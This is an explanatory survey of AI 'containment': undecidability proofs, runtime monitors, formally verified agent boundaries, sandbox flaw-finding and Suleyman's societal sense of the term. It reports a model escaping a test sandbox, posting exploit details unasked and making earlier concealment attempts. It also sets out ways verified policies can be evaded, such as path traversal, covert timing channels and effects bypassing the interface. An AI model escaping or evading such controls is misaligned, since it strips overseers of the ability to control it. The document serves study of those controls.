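The physicist Matthew Fox relies on a similar distinction in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. He agrees that containment would be undecidable by Rice's theorem if his ban on leaking classified information covered only a machine's output. But the ban also covers how the machine computes that output, and two programs can compute the same function while only one of them leaks information as it runs. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't settle whether containment in this sense is decidable, and Fox concludes, against Alfonseca and colleagues, that the question remains open.

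He suspects that containment is undecidable, partly because of Yudkowsky's AI-box role-plays. These are poor evidence, since a gatekeeper's weakness does not affect whether an algorithm can classify programs. A version of HaltHarm gives a better argument. Suppose the only classified information is one long string of digits, and a leak means writing this string in memory. A program could run any T, encoded so that the string never appears, and write the string only when T halts. The program then leaks exactly when T halts, so containment is undecidable for this secret. With a larger or vaguer set of secrets, it is harder to say whether containment is decidable, because the run of T might itself contain one.

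Pérez-Acle looks at a question that a plain statement of undecidability leaves out, whether finite evidence can at least settle the cases on one side. The answers for three kinds of rule are:

| Rule | Can evidence expose every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the output depend on a secret | No | No |
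| Always answer eventually | No | No |
| Any of these, within a fixed number of steps | Yes | Yes |

If a program ever breaks the first rule, anyone who watches long enough will see it. Leaks are harder to prove, because the observer has to run the program twice with different secrets and compare what it publishes. If one run has published a report and the other has published nothing, the second may never publish, which would be a leak, or it may only be slow, which would not be a leak in Pérez-Acle's model because the observer ignores timing. In this respect, containment in a sense close to Lampson's is harder to check than containment as the absence of harm.

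### One program at a time

Undecidability limits procedures that must work for every program. Alfonseca and colleagues note that Turing's result "does not assert that no program can be predicted to halt". Similarly, Kang and Kim point out that no single procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones, but that it can still be possible to prove a particular program safe.

A proof that a program is safe usually depends on an invariant, a property of the program's state that is true at the start, stays true after every step and rules out harm. A short proof can therefore cover infinitely many runs without following any of them. But some safe programs cannot be proved safe within a given system of mathematics, and nobody searching for a proof can be sure when to give up.

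*On Controllability of AI* had already raised this objection to an early version of the paper, remarking that Alfonseca and colleagues succeed "but only for arbitrary programs". In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue from the same point that developers should assemble an AI from parts they have proved safe, using operations that preserve the proof, rather than build it first and then try to verify it.

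Melo and colleagues also want every AI to be certain to halt. One pass through an ordinary neural network always halts because it takes a fixed amount of calculation. An agent that calls the network in a loop might never halt, so it needs a limit on the number of steps. Once the AI has halted, a second program can check the output and replace anything unacceptable with a harmless default. Within those limits, the final output is guaranteed to be acceptable, but somebody has to write the program that checks it, and Melo and colleagues describe that as the main difficulty.

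Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this argument and replied that methods for proving programs correct work only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. A superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any algorithm, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They think it would need these features to help people with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

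The reply's argument about the expressiveness of the language is weak, because a language that can express any algorithm can also express programs that are easy to prove safe, including the interpreter that skips HarmHumans(). Engineers wrote the verified seL4 kernel mostly in C, a general-purpose language. The argument about the inputs and the goal is stronger. Nobody knows how to describe the state of the world, or define harm, precisely enough for a proof, and a superintelligence would be far more complicated than a kernel. These obstacles are serious but practical, and computability theory does not show how large they are.

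Gumbau Mezquita defends the pessimistic side with a different argument about systems that rewrite their own code. Under fairly general conditions, no algorithm can determine whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. A proof about one finite, halting machine, of the kind Melo and colleagues want, would not carry over to the machine once it had rewritten itself. Gumbau Mezquita grants that people can in principle verify a single fixed, finite system. They could also refuse every change that lacks its own proof, which would keep the guarantee but rule out some harmless improvements.

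### Blocking harmless programs

The theorem shows that a control strategy must block some harmless programs if it always reaches a decision and never lets a harmful program run. It does not show that harm is unavoidable, because a strategy that blocks every program prevents all harm. Such a strategy needs only one line of code, and it fails only the second half of the definition, which requires harmless programs to run.

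How much this matters depends on which programs it blocks. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, whose verifier admits only programs that it can prove safe. Pérez-Acle also tested a rule on every possible machine of a very simple type. The rule admitted only machines with no forbidden instruction anywhere, and it never let a harmful one through. It admitted 71.9% of the harmless machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

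No improvement to the rule can reduce the loss to zero. Given any checker that never approves a harmful program, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for the checker's approval of its own code and does something forbidden only if it finds that approval. The checker can never approve this program, so the program never does anything forbidden, and the checker fails to admit a harmless program.

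Nobody is likely to need that program. Pérez-Acle argues that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing forbidden. Such a list may be easy to write for a company that wants to run a dozen particular programs, but perhaps not for a superintelligence that people want to use for everything.

### Time limits and small errors

Real computers have finite memory, and people can limit how long a program runs. Either restriction makes the question decidable in principle. An operator can find out whether HaltHarm will harm anyone within an hour by running it in isolation for an hour.

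Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right cannot do much better than this in the worst case. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted, so any checker that finishes well before the time limit will be wrong about some program. Checking every possible memory state is no better, because a machine with only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

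Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate answers are possible. They write that, in the best case, people will have to live with "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. Their 2016 preprint lacks this passage, and its abstract says that "such containment" is impossible in principle. The 2021 abstract says "total containment" instead, which is a more modest claim.

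A checker's error rate can include both harmful programs it approves and harmless programs it blocks. A checker that approves only programs it can prove safe, using a sound method, makes only the second kind of error. The theorem therefore does not imply that every checker must sometimes approve a harmful program.

The rate also depends on where the programs come from. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% of which were unsafe, and watching each one for 128 steps caught every unsafe program. But when Pérez-Acle wrote programs to defeat seven quick checkers, each checker was wrong about the program written to defeat it at all eight time limits tested. A low error rate on ordinary software would therefore offer little assurance if a superintelligence were choosing the programs. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly note that people use smartphones every day without any proof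 of safety, but they do not think it obvious that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

### Stopping the harmful step

Control can only disable a program or let it run to the end. A monitor could instead let the program run and stop it when it attempts something forbidden. With HaltHarm, the monitor would let T run without a time limit and intercept the call to HarmHumans() if T halted. This would prevent the harm without predicting whether T halts. The call is easy to intercept because HarmHumans() is an explicit operation, which is also why the proof is so simple.

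In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out the limits of this method. His monitor has access only to the steps a program has taken and the one it is about to take, not to later steps or to what the program would have done in other circumstances. One of his examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in one state, moves to a second when the program reads a file, and from then on terminates the program if it tries to send anything.

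Schneider showed that monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens, where every violation occurs at a definite step. A rule that every request must eventually get an answer is not a safety property, because at any moment the answer might still be coming. A rule against information leaks is not one either, because whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and the monitor sees only one run. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as a ban on all messages. The strictest rule forbids every run, which is the strategy of blocking everything.

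Even to enforce a safety property, the monitor must be able to stop the program, and the program must be unable to tamper with the monitor. For example, a monitor cannot enforce a rule that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a file, because it cannot stop time. The monitor must also recognise every relevant step. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside it, and that a rule about sending messages works only if its definition of sending covers them all.

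Real harm seldom comes as a single labelled instruction. Deleting a file or making a payment comes close to this, and a monitor can intercept either. But if an AI sends someone a chemical recipe, the harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. To judge whether sending it would cause harm, the monitor would have to predict people's behaviour. That is a different problem from the one in the theorem, and it may be just as hard in practice.

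Kang and Kim add that people who use a monitor still need a proof, but they have to prove that every route out of the system passes through the monitor rather than that the program will never attempt anything harmful. If the routes are few enough to list, engineers can check this directly. The remaining risk is that the list does not match the system they are running.

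## Containment as a proven software boundary

Moon and Varshney define containment as a property of this kind of monitor, which in their work is the agentic framework. They call it the containment layer. The layer contains an AI if every effect it allows complies with a stated policy, whichever actions the AI chooses. Their method, containment verification, is to prove this in a form a computer can check.

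The AI can act only by choosing from a fixed list of action types, such as reading a file or calling a tool, and filling in the details. In the proof, Moon and Varshney replace the AI with a "havoc oracle", a procedure that has no code of its own and may return any action on the list at any time. The proof has to hold for everything the procedure could return, so it needs no assumptions about the model's training, intelligence or goals.

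Moon and Varshney rank safety methods by how many situations a guarantee covers. Red-teaming covers only the attacks someone tried, and alignment training at best covers the kinds of input its developers assumed. A proof about every possible action covers anything the AI can do through the interface. They put sandboxes in the weakest group, alongside red-teaming, because engineers audit them rather than prove them correct. That describes most sandboxes in use, but the proof of the seL4 kernel shows that the layers beneath an agent can have strong guarantees.

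### The soundness theorem

The theorem compares two descriptions of the containment layer. The abstract model *M* is simple enough that one can prove it obeys the policy. The detailed model *I* describes how the real program works. At each step, a system in state *s* receives an action *a*, produces an event *e* at the boundary and moves to a new state *s′*. A refusal is an event with no effect. A policy is a condition on *s*, *a*, *e* and *s′*, written Φ for the abstract model and Π for the program.

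The program "refines" the abstract model if there is a way to match their states and events so that:

1. The two starting states match.
2. Whenever the states match and *I* takes a step in response to an action, *M* can respond to the same action with a matching event and end in a matching state.
3. If the step in *M* satisfies Φ, the matching step in *I* satisfies Π.

The theorem then has two premises. The first is that every step of *M* satisfies Φ for every possible sequence of actions *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on. The second is that *I* refines *M*. It follows that, for every possible sequence of actions,

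Π(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁) is true for every step *i* ≥ 0.

This means the program never breaks the policy, whatever the AI does. To prove this for any run of the program, we use conditions 1 and 2 to construct a run of the abstract model, one step at a time, from the same actions. By the first premise, the abstract run satisfies Φ throughout, so by condition 3 the program's run obeys the policy too.

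Like Pérez-Acle's checkable lists, this method avoids the impossibility theorem by refusing some harmless actions instead of predicting which ones will do harm.

*M* and *I* are only models. To apply the theorem to a running agent, Moon and Varshney must also assume what they call effect exclusivity, which means that every external effect available to the agent passes through the interface and appears in the model as an event.

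### An assistant with three actions

Suppose a company gives an AI assistant three actions. Read(*f*) reads the file *f*, Send(*d*, *x*) sends the text *x* to the address *d*, and Stop ends the session. The company does not want data to go to outside addresses. If *C* is the set of company addresses, the policy is that *d* must belong to *C* whenever the event is sent(*d*, *x*). The abstract model works like this:

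| Action | Event | Why it obeys the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Read(*f*) | read(*f*) | Nothing is sent |
| Send(*d*, *x*), with *d* in *C* | sent(*d*, *x*) | The address is inside the company |
| Send(*d*, *x*), with *d* not in *C* | no effect | Nothing is sent |
| Stop | no effect | Nothing is sent |

These four rows cover every action, even though the possible files, addresses and texts are unlimited. No row depends on what happened earlier, so the policy holds for every sequence of actions, which establishes the first premise.

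The real program does more than the abstract model. For example, it might keep a log and retry failed messages. The log doesn't affect what the program sends, so the proof can ignore it when matching states, but retries do. Suppose the program mistakes a refused message for a failed one, and the retry code doesn't check addresses. The program could then produce sent(*d*, *x*) for an outside address. The abstract model has no matching step, so condition 2 fails and the proof checker rejects the proof until somebody adds the missing check.

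This argument does not depend on the assistant's intentions. The assistant might try to send the payroll to an outside address because it mistyped a colleague's name, because it followed hidden instructions in a document, or because it planned to pass the data to an accomplice. In each case the action is Send(*d*, *x*) with *d* not in *C*, so the third row applies. It still applies if the assistant has read the program's code and the proof.

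The assistant can still do harm without breaking the policy. It could send the payroll to a colleague who has no right to see it, or to a company mailing list with outside members. It could lie convincingly to a colleague. It might signal to an outside observer through the timing of permitted messages, a covert channel that neither model includes. A policy that restricts only addresses would also have allowed Claude's upload of a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account.

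### Whether a refused request is a failure

Other researchers have given similar guarantees with slightly different definitions. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) defines "capability containment" for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Each skill declares the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or using the network. If *D* is the declared set and *T* is the set of capabilities that appear in a session, the skill is contained when *T* ⊆ *D*, meaning every capability in *T* is also in *D*.

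Metere counts refused requests as part of the session. If a skill declares only file reading and the model requests network access, *T* is no longer inside *D*, even if the software refuses. For Moon and Varshney, that refusal is containment working. Metere also treats the model as an adversary that can request anything, so on a literal reading the model could break containment just by requesting something undeclared.

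Metere's condition also doesn't depend on the details of a request. Once a skill has declared network access, it can send data to any address and still meet the condition. The condition therefore can't express the company's rule unless each address is a separate capability.

The other differences are smaller. In *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026), the controller sometimes replaces a rejected action with a safe one instead of doing nothing, and its guarantee holds "for any proposal source". *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) uses a similar step-by-step proof and assumes that actions have no side effects outside the model, an assumption close to effect exclusivity.

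### What the PocketFlow proof covers

Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that runs the same basic loop as larger ones such as LangChain. Their models and proofs are in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic proof checker. The interface has four types of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps.

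Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs, and tried to repair any proof that Dafny rejected. An AI that has seen a program might write a specification that just restates what the program does, and proving that the program meets it would show nothing about safety. To prevent this, the AI normally wrote the safety rules from a description of the interface, without access to the code. The software then checked that each specification was valid Dafny, that the proof failed with most of its content removed, and that it failed after an AI inserted a plausible mistake.

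Moon and Varshney carried out four runs on two workflows, including some in which the AI could see the code. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. The researchers also compiled the verified code into Python and gave it a mix of permitted and forbidden actions. The compiled program recorded only permitted events. This test is weaker than the proof, because the record would not include any effect that the program failed to record.

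One of the accepted specifications had a rule with nothing to check. The second workflow was supposed to open only documents on an approved list, but the template for the safety rules had places for tools and none for documents. When the AI could see the code, it left the list of tool calls empty, so the rule that every recorded tool call must be on the approved list was automatically true. The specification passed all three checks even though nothing in it restricted the documents. When the AI could not see the code, it put documents in the places meant for tools, so the rule did restrict them. Moon and Varshney propose another check to catch rules that are true only because a list is always empty.

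A rule can also be too weak. The proof requires the path of every recorded file to start with the path of the workspace. If this check only compares text, /workspace/../payroll would pass, although the two dots mean "go up one folder" and the path leads out of the workspace. Unless another part of the program resolves such paths first, the agent could obey the rule and still read the payroll.

Moon and Varshney's proof assumes a fixed set of approved tools, but an agent that works for weeks may need new permissions. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, uses formal methods to reason about such changes, including what Watson calls a "containment query". This moves part of the problem from the program to the policy, which the proof takes as given.

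### When one of the actions is a shell

The guarantee is strongest when the list of actions is narrow. Suppose the company adds a fourth action, Run(*c*), which runs any command *c* on the computer. The abstract model now records only that a command ran, although the command could send any file to any address. Moon and Varshney accept that such a general-purpose action leaves their guarantee no stronger than whatever controls that action. This restriction is serious because programming agents usually need to run commands.

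In *Tether* (2026), Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues try to recover some of the guarantee by looking at what each command does. Their system runs the command on a temporary layer over the file system, records its requests to the operating system, and holds its network requests at a proxy. It translates these observations into 11 abstract actions, such as copying a file or uploading one. If the policy allows every action, the system makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

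The system also labels data. For example, an agent is allowed to upload a harmless report to an outside site. If the agent then copies a confidential list of servers into the report, the report gets the confidential label too, and the system blocks the same upload command. The label would follow the data through any number of intermediate files.

A program's requests don't always show exactly where its data went, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Sistla and colleagues treat the second as containing data from the first, even if it does not. The system therefore blocks some harmless work, as Schneider's analysis of monitors would suggest. On two sets of programming tasks, it blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs.

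It blocked all the attacks within its scope. That scope excludes attacks through databases and background services that the system does not trace, although the system can block access to them entirely. It also excludes attacks that break no data-flow rule, such as deliberately bad code. Sistla and colleagues prove properties of their policies in Lean, another language for computer-checked proofs, but they test the translation from system requests to abstract actions instead of proving it correct. An error in that translation could let a forbidden action through even if every proof is correct.

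### The layers underneath

Moon and Varshney say that a more capable AI does not weaken their guarantee, because the guarantee depends on how ordinary software behaves. This is true of the theorem, but effect exclusivity is harder to maintain against an AI that is good at finding flaws in the operating system. Their example is Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that went undisclosed for nearly a decade and lets a program gain privileges it should not have. An AI that can run its own code has many more ways to exploit such a flaw than one limited to three narrow actions.

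Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who concluded from the success of GPT 5.6-Cyber that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain an agent with strong hacking skills. The tester says this is because there are too many places to attack, even in an innocuous feature such as a display.

In *Mythos and the Unverified Cage*, Blain (2026) argues that developers should use formal methods on the sandbox before they put a model inside it. Blain's tool, COBALT, looks for arithmetic errors in C and C++ programs, where numbers usually have a fixed size. An unsigned 32-bit integer, for example, goes up to 4,294,967,295 and then starts again at 0. COBALT looks for calculations whose results fall outside the range and for conversions that change a number's value.

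Blain found an example in F Prime, NASA software for spacecraft. Before comparing two values, the program checks that a block of memory is at least twice the size of one value. If that size is 2,147,483,649, doubling it gives 4,294,967,298, which wraps round to 2. The check passes, and the program reads memory far beyond the end of the block.

COBALT finds such cases with Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions or shows that none exist. It extracts the calculation, lets the inputs take any value, and uses Z3 to check whether the error can occur. Any values Z3 finds will trigger the error in that calculation. If there are none, the calculation is safe within the stated limits. For instance, multiplying a number by 16 can overflow 32 bits, but not if the number is at most 268,435,455.

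Blain describes four main findings:

| Software | Error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's Core Flight Executive | A conversion cuts off half of an identifier, so different identifiers can look the same | Blain reported it |
| wolfSSL, a cryptography library | A calculation exceeds the largest signed number | The developers fixed it but confirmed no security impact |
| Eclipse Mosquitto, a messaging server | A length counter goes below zero and becomes 65,529 | A maintainer acknowledged it |
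| NASA's F Prime | A doubled size wraps round to a small number | Blain reported it |

None of these programs is an AI sandbox, but the findings show that COBALT can detect this type of error in real software, so it could plausibly do the same in a sandbox. Blain also states that the receiving teams acknowledged every reported pattern, but for the two NASA programs the paper says only that Blain reported the errors and includes no response.

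One of the proofs is empty in much the same way as the rule about tool calls. To confirm the wolfSSL fix, Blain uses Z3 to check whether a 32-bit number can be larger than the largest 32-bit number. It can't, with or without the fix. The fix does work, but it works because the C language defines what happens when an unsigned number overflows, which it doesn't do for signed numbers.

Even a sound result of this kind covers much less than Moon and Varshney's theorem. Blain's models include only the relevant arithmetic, so other parts of the program might make a reported error unreachable. A program that passes could also have a different kind of flaw.

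### The Claude Mythos escape

The "Mythos" in Blain's title is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that broke out of a sandbox during a test. Blain argues that COBALT could have found the flaw beforehand if the sandbox's code was available in a form the tool can analyze, the flaw was the relevant type of arithmetic error, and the tool's checks covered that pattern. Blain had not seen the code, and the idea that the flaw was arithmetic comes from secondary reports, which Blain treats as unverified. Anthropic says only that the model used a "moderately sophisticated multi-step exploit" to get broad internet access from a system that should have reached just a few services.

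Blain also ran COBALT on OpenBSD, an operating system in which the model had found a 27-year-old arithmetic error, and COBALT flagged a similar pattern in the networking code. But Anthropic has published nothing that connects the OpenBSD error with the escape, so this result is not evidence of how the model got out.

Blain calls the argument about the flaw conditional, but some of the paper's account of the incident is wrong. Blain writes that the model emailed a researcher without instruction and then tried to hide what it had done. According to Anthropic, a simulated user had told the model to escape and find a way to message the researcher, so the email was part of the task. The model also posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. Anthropic reports attempts at concealment by early versions of the model, but as separate incidents.

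The paper proposes a further check on an agent's actions before they take effect, and shows that the email would have failed five of the check's six conditions. Blocking that email would have stopped the model from completing the test. Blain acknowledges that the check works only on actions that pass through it, so a model that had already escaped might be able to avoid it.

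## Containment as keeping a technology under society's control

A proof about one company's software does not stop another company from building the same agent without it. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, uses "containment" for this wider problem. He wrote *The Coming Wave* (2023) with the writer and publisher Michael Bhaskar. The wave is AI together with synthetic biology, the design and engineering of living organisms.

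*An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (2025) defines containment as the "overarching ability to control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies". Sometimes that means stopping a technology from spreading in the first place. The book's online glossary adds the ability to monitor technologies. According to the glossary, the containment problem is that technology tends "to diffuse widely in waves" and produces new effects, some of them harmful, that nobody can foresee or control.

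For Suleyman, containment is an ability that people might have, whereas the containment problem is a tendency of technologies. The problem would remain even if society gained the ability he wants, because technologies would still have that tendency. He writes that if this aspect of technology cannot be eliminated, "it might be curtailed". In most of the other senses of the term, the problem is how to achieve containment, so achieving it solves the problem.

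The two definitions conflict if taken literally, because nobody can control effects that are impossible to control. The excerpt suggests a more sensible reading, in which inventors lose control of what other people do with their inventions but society can still restrict the technology. Thomas Edison wanted the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and was horrified that most people just wanted to play music. Refrigerator makers did not foresee that the CFCs they used would damage the ozone layer. Suleyman calls such harmful surprises "revenge effects". But governments agreed to restrict CFCs in 1987 and later phased them out, so they could still control an effect that nobody had predicted.

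### The argument from history

In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman bases his case for worrying mostly on history. Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain who reviewed the book for Air University, counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies in it, all of which spread across the world. The examples in Wally Boston's summary of the book include fire, writing, the printing press and airplanes. Cheaper and better versions attracted more users, whose demand paid for further improvements.

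People did try to stop some of these technologies. P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment* lists the book's examples, which include resistance to the crossbow and the flying shuttle (a weaving device), and attempts by Tokugawa Japan and the Chinese emperor Qianlong to keep out foreign technology. None of these efforts worked in the long run. According to Aibrary's summary of the book, only nuclear weapons have been partly contained, because they are so expensive and destructive that only nine countries have them. Even that containment is fragile. In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina, and one of its hydrogen bombs came within a single switch of detonating.

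This record is weaker evidence than it looks. The glossary defines a wave as the global spread of technologies based on a new general-purpose one, so a contained technology would not count as a wave. The count of 24 waves shows that many important technologies spread, but not how many attempts at containment failed. How long containment has to last also matters. Aibrary says the Ottoman Empire resisted the printing press for nearly 300 years, and even a 30-year delay might be very valuable to people trying to make AI safe.

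Suleyman gives better reasons to expect AI to spread: competition between countries, huge financial rewards and an open research culture. He also thinks four features of the new technologies make them harder to contain: they improve very fast (he calls this "hyper-evolution"), have uses almost everywhere, let small groups have disproportionate effects, and increasingly act without human direction.

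In Heuer (2024), *Our way of life will change with artificial intelligence*, an interview, he concedes that containment looks almost impossible in many respects but still says, "It must be possible, for all our sakes." This is a reason to try, but not evidence that trying will succeed. He gave a more practical reason in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, a September 2023 interview, saying that people can keep control of AI because it depends on physical things such as chips and fibre-optic cables. Governments can regulate these things, but that helps more with controlling the training of a large new model than with recovering copies of one that people have already downloaded.

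### Ten steps

The book ends with a programme of ten steps, meant to reinforce one another:

1. Start an "Apollo programme" for technical safety.
2. Audit AI models, including what they are able to do.
3. Use choke points, such as the supply of advanced chips, to buy time.
4. Get critics of the technology to help build it.
5. Give companies motives other than profit.
6. Help governments understand, build and regulate technology.
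7. Agree treaties against the spread of the most dangerous capabilities.
8. Build a culture in which laboratories admit failures and share what they learn from them.
9. Create a popular movement that demands controls.
10. Make all of these work together.

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* (2023), the last step is to move to a fairly stable new equilibrium without relying too much on delay.

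Sandboxes, proofs and the other methods that computer scientists call containment would mostly belong to the first step. The other steps concern people and institutions, and some would have serious drawbacks. P2P Foundation quotes a passage in which Suleyman accepts that limiting proliferation means "real censorship, possibly well beyond national borders". He says he is not always sure where the right balance lies, but he believes complete openness would be disastrous. He also opposes banning everything, because he thinks doing without new technologies could lead to catastrophe too.

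### When a technology is out of control

Suleyman wants to contain a class of technologies, including systems that nobody has built yet. The boundary is social and legal, made up of licences, treaties, company rules and public pressure, and no single person or committee has the authority to open it. Containment fails if the technologies spread harmfully or people misuse them.

This kind of failure can happen without any AI escaping. Suppose a laboratory legally publishes a capable model, and a small group downloads it and uses it to help make a biological weapon. The model runs on the group's own computers and does what its users ask. Society has lost control of what people do with the technology, even though the model has not got out of a sandbox or tricked a gatekeeper. Conversely, an AI could break out of a test machine and do some damage before its developers shut it down, without becoming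 available to anyone else or any harder to regulate.

How much spread counts as failure is less clear. Suleyman gave Axios the example of today's "unbelievably safe" aircraft, which he considers successfully contained by a strict licensing regime. But Boston lists airplanes among the technologies that spread around the world, and Suleyman told Heuer in 2024 that the "whole historical drift of technology is that it has never been contained". Aircraft are contained in the sense that governments control how people build and fly them, even though they are widespread. Much of the historical argument instead takes containment to mean that few people have a technology, while licensing AI would achieve only government control.

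It is also unclear what has to spread for containment to fail. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether Suleyman was speeding up a dangerous race, because his company at the time, Inflection AI, planned to train much larger models than GPT-4. Suleyman replied that the main threat to the stability of the nation-state was "the proliferation of power", rather than the existence of the models. He said he was not in the camp that thinks a model "suddenly ... gets out of the box" and deceives people. One reader objected that even if a company keeps its model's weights secret, selling access to the model distributes much of the model's power. If the reader is right, a model can be securely boxed in the laboratory's data centre and still contribute to the failure Suleyman fears.

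### The Cold War comparison

The word "containment" reminds many readers of the American policy of limiting the Soviet Union's expansion. When Axios asked Suleyman about this in 2023, he said he thought keeping control of AI would take the same kind of long-range master plan, though he did not see technology as a Soviet-style adversary.

The comparison with Cold War containment fits his sense of the word better than the sense of sealing an AI inside a computer. Governments had to maintain that policy for decades, with allies, against something they could not lock up, and it could suffer a setback in one country without failing altogether. Some of the methods are also similar, such as controlling exports of sensitive technology. Axios reports that the thinking behind export controls against China could also apply at home, to limit who develops the most powerful AI.

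Technology spreads for different reasons than Soviet power did, though. Many separate people want to use it or make money from it, and nobody can make an agreement on its behalf, whereas the Soviet government could negotiate, sign treaties and order its forces to withdraw. Any treaty has to be with the countries and companies that develop the technology, so a government containing AI has to restrain itself and its own companies as well as its rivals.

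### Two military reviews

Worley finds the book too alarmist and thinks Suleyman undermines his own appeal for containment by showing how often it has failed. He calls the book's ten steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of the bureaucracy and cost involved, but accepts them as a starting point for discussion.

Worley's own example of containment is much more modest. He asked Google's chatbot, Gemini Advanced, whether it agreed with the book, and it gave a noncommittal answer. Worley treats this answer as an attempt at "technological containment" because developers had put guardrails on the chatbot's output. But guardrails on one product do little to limit who else can build a chatbot or what they do with it.

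Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), reviewing *The Coming Wave* for the National Defense University's journal, think Suleyman is "spot on" about the containment problem. They describe it as the question of how to contain the unforeseen consequences of the power that AI and synthetic biology give to individuals and groups. This is closer to the usual meaning of "problem" than the glossary's definition, which describes a tendency. They disagree with his reliance on the nation-state. They argue that almost anyone could eventually use Chinese or American advances, so no country can expect to contain them alone. Containment therefore has to be international, and states would have to give up some sovereignty.

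Suleyman had partly answered both criticisms before either review appeared. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that comparing restrictions on open-source AI to stopping rain by catching it in your hands was a "very good rebuttal". He agreed that the task was "insanely hard" but said that people still had to discuss it. He also said he had framed the book around the nation-state partly because national security officials respond to talk of misuse and threats to the state, whereas talk of superintelligence puts policymakers off. This explains his emphasis on states but does not show that they can contain the technology. Khooshabeh and Underwood somewhat overstate their disagreement with him, since treaties are one of his ten steps, but they are right that treaties work only if states accept limits on themselves.

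### Whether containment comes before alignment

By late 2025, Suleyman was writing about superintelligence himself. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he asks how people are going to "contain (secure and control), let alone align" a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. He says they would have to do both "constantly, in perpetuity", because the system could keep improving itself. Babcock and colleagues, by contrast, hoped to stop containing an AI once it shared human values.

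The same essay says that every laboratory, start-up and government has to take part. This resembles the book, but the book is about containing who can obtain and use a technology, whereas the essay is mainly about containing systems that might act against people. Everyone has to take part because anyone might build such a system.

The essay also proposes that Microsoft avoid part of the problem by building superintelligent systems for particular fields, such as medicine, with limits on their autonomy. Suleyman expects these to pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges" than a system that can do everything. That is plausible for an individual system, which would have fewer ways to cause harm. It is less obviously true of the technology as a whole, because a specialised biology system could be exactly what a malicious group wants and might be easier to copy.

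Suleyman's most direct statement that containment must come before alignment was a post on X in January 2026. *Microsoft AI CEO* (2026), a news report, quotes him as writing, "Containment has to come first—or alignment is the equivalent of asking nicely." The report explains containment as limiting what AI can do and alignment as making it care enough not to harm people.

Here he must mean the individual system, because alignment concerns a system's goals and behaviour, and a whole class of technologies has no goals to align. He also writes in the post, "You can't steer something you can't control", which would be an odd description of models spreading among thousands of companies. His distinction is close to Bostrom's distinction between capability control and motivation selection, but he adds that capability control comes first.

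That order makes sense for testing, since developers need a way to limit a system before they know whether it is aligned. But "asking nicely" is unfair to alignment research, because training changes how a model behaves. And if a superintelligence could defeat any barrier, as Chalmers expected, developers would have to align it before they made it that capable.

Suleyman's statements in the autumn of 2026 were also mostly about systems. On 14 September, Microsoft published a code of conduct for its models, built around systems designed to stay firmly under human control (Hürriyet Daily News, *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct*, 2026). Two days later, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported Suleyman's warning that Anthropic's way of training Claude could make AI impossible to control.

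At the end of November he made alignment a condition for building a system at all. The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) quotes him as telling Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", and that "we should stop entirely" in that case. This is compatible with his post in January, because a developer could contain a system first and still refuse to continue without a way to align it. But it gives alignment more weight, since containment alone would no longer justify going ahead.

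Deciding not to build something also counts as containment in the book's sense, provided that everyone does it. Suleyman told Wiblin in 2023 that staying out himself "certainly doesn't reduce the likelihood" that others would develop the models. By that reasoning, a company that stops alone avoids creating a dangerous system but does not contain the technology. In Herrera (2026), *Microsoft AI chief*, he called for laboratories to coordinate and disclose their models' capabilities to responsible third parties. He acknowledged that they would first have to find a neutral evaluator, decide how the evaluation would work, set a timetable and settle the details with regulators. The proposal is close to the second of his ten steps, although he now calls it "coordination".

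## What counts as a failure: the definitions applied to the escapes of 2026

Suleyman's appeals for coordination followed a summer in which several laboratories disclosed that their AI agents had got into other organisations' computers during tests. Under most definitions of containment, something failed in these incidents, but the definitions differ on what. In the best-documented case, the failure could have begun as much as two months earlier under one definition than under another.

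### The attack on Hugging Face

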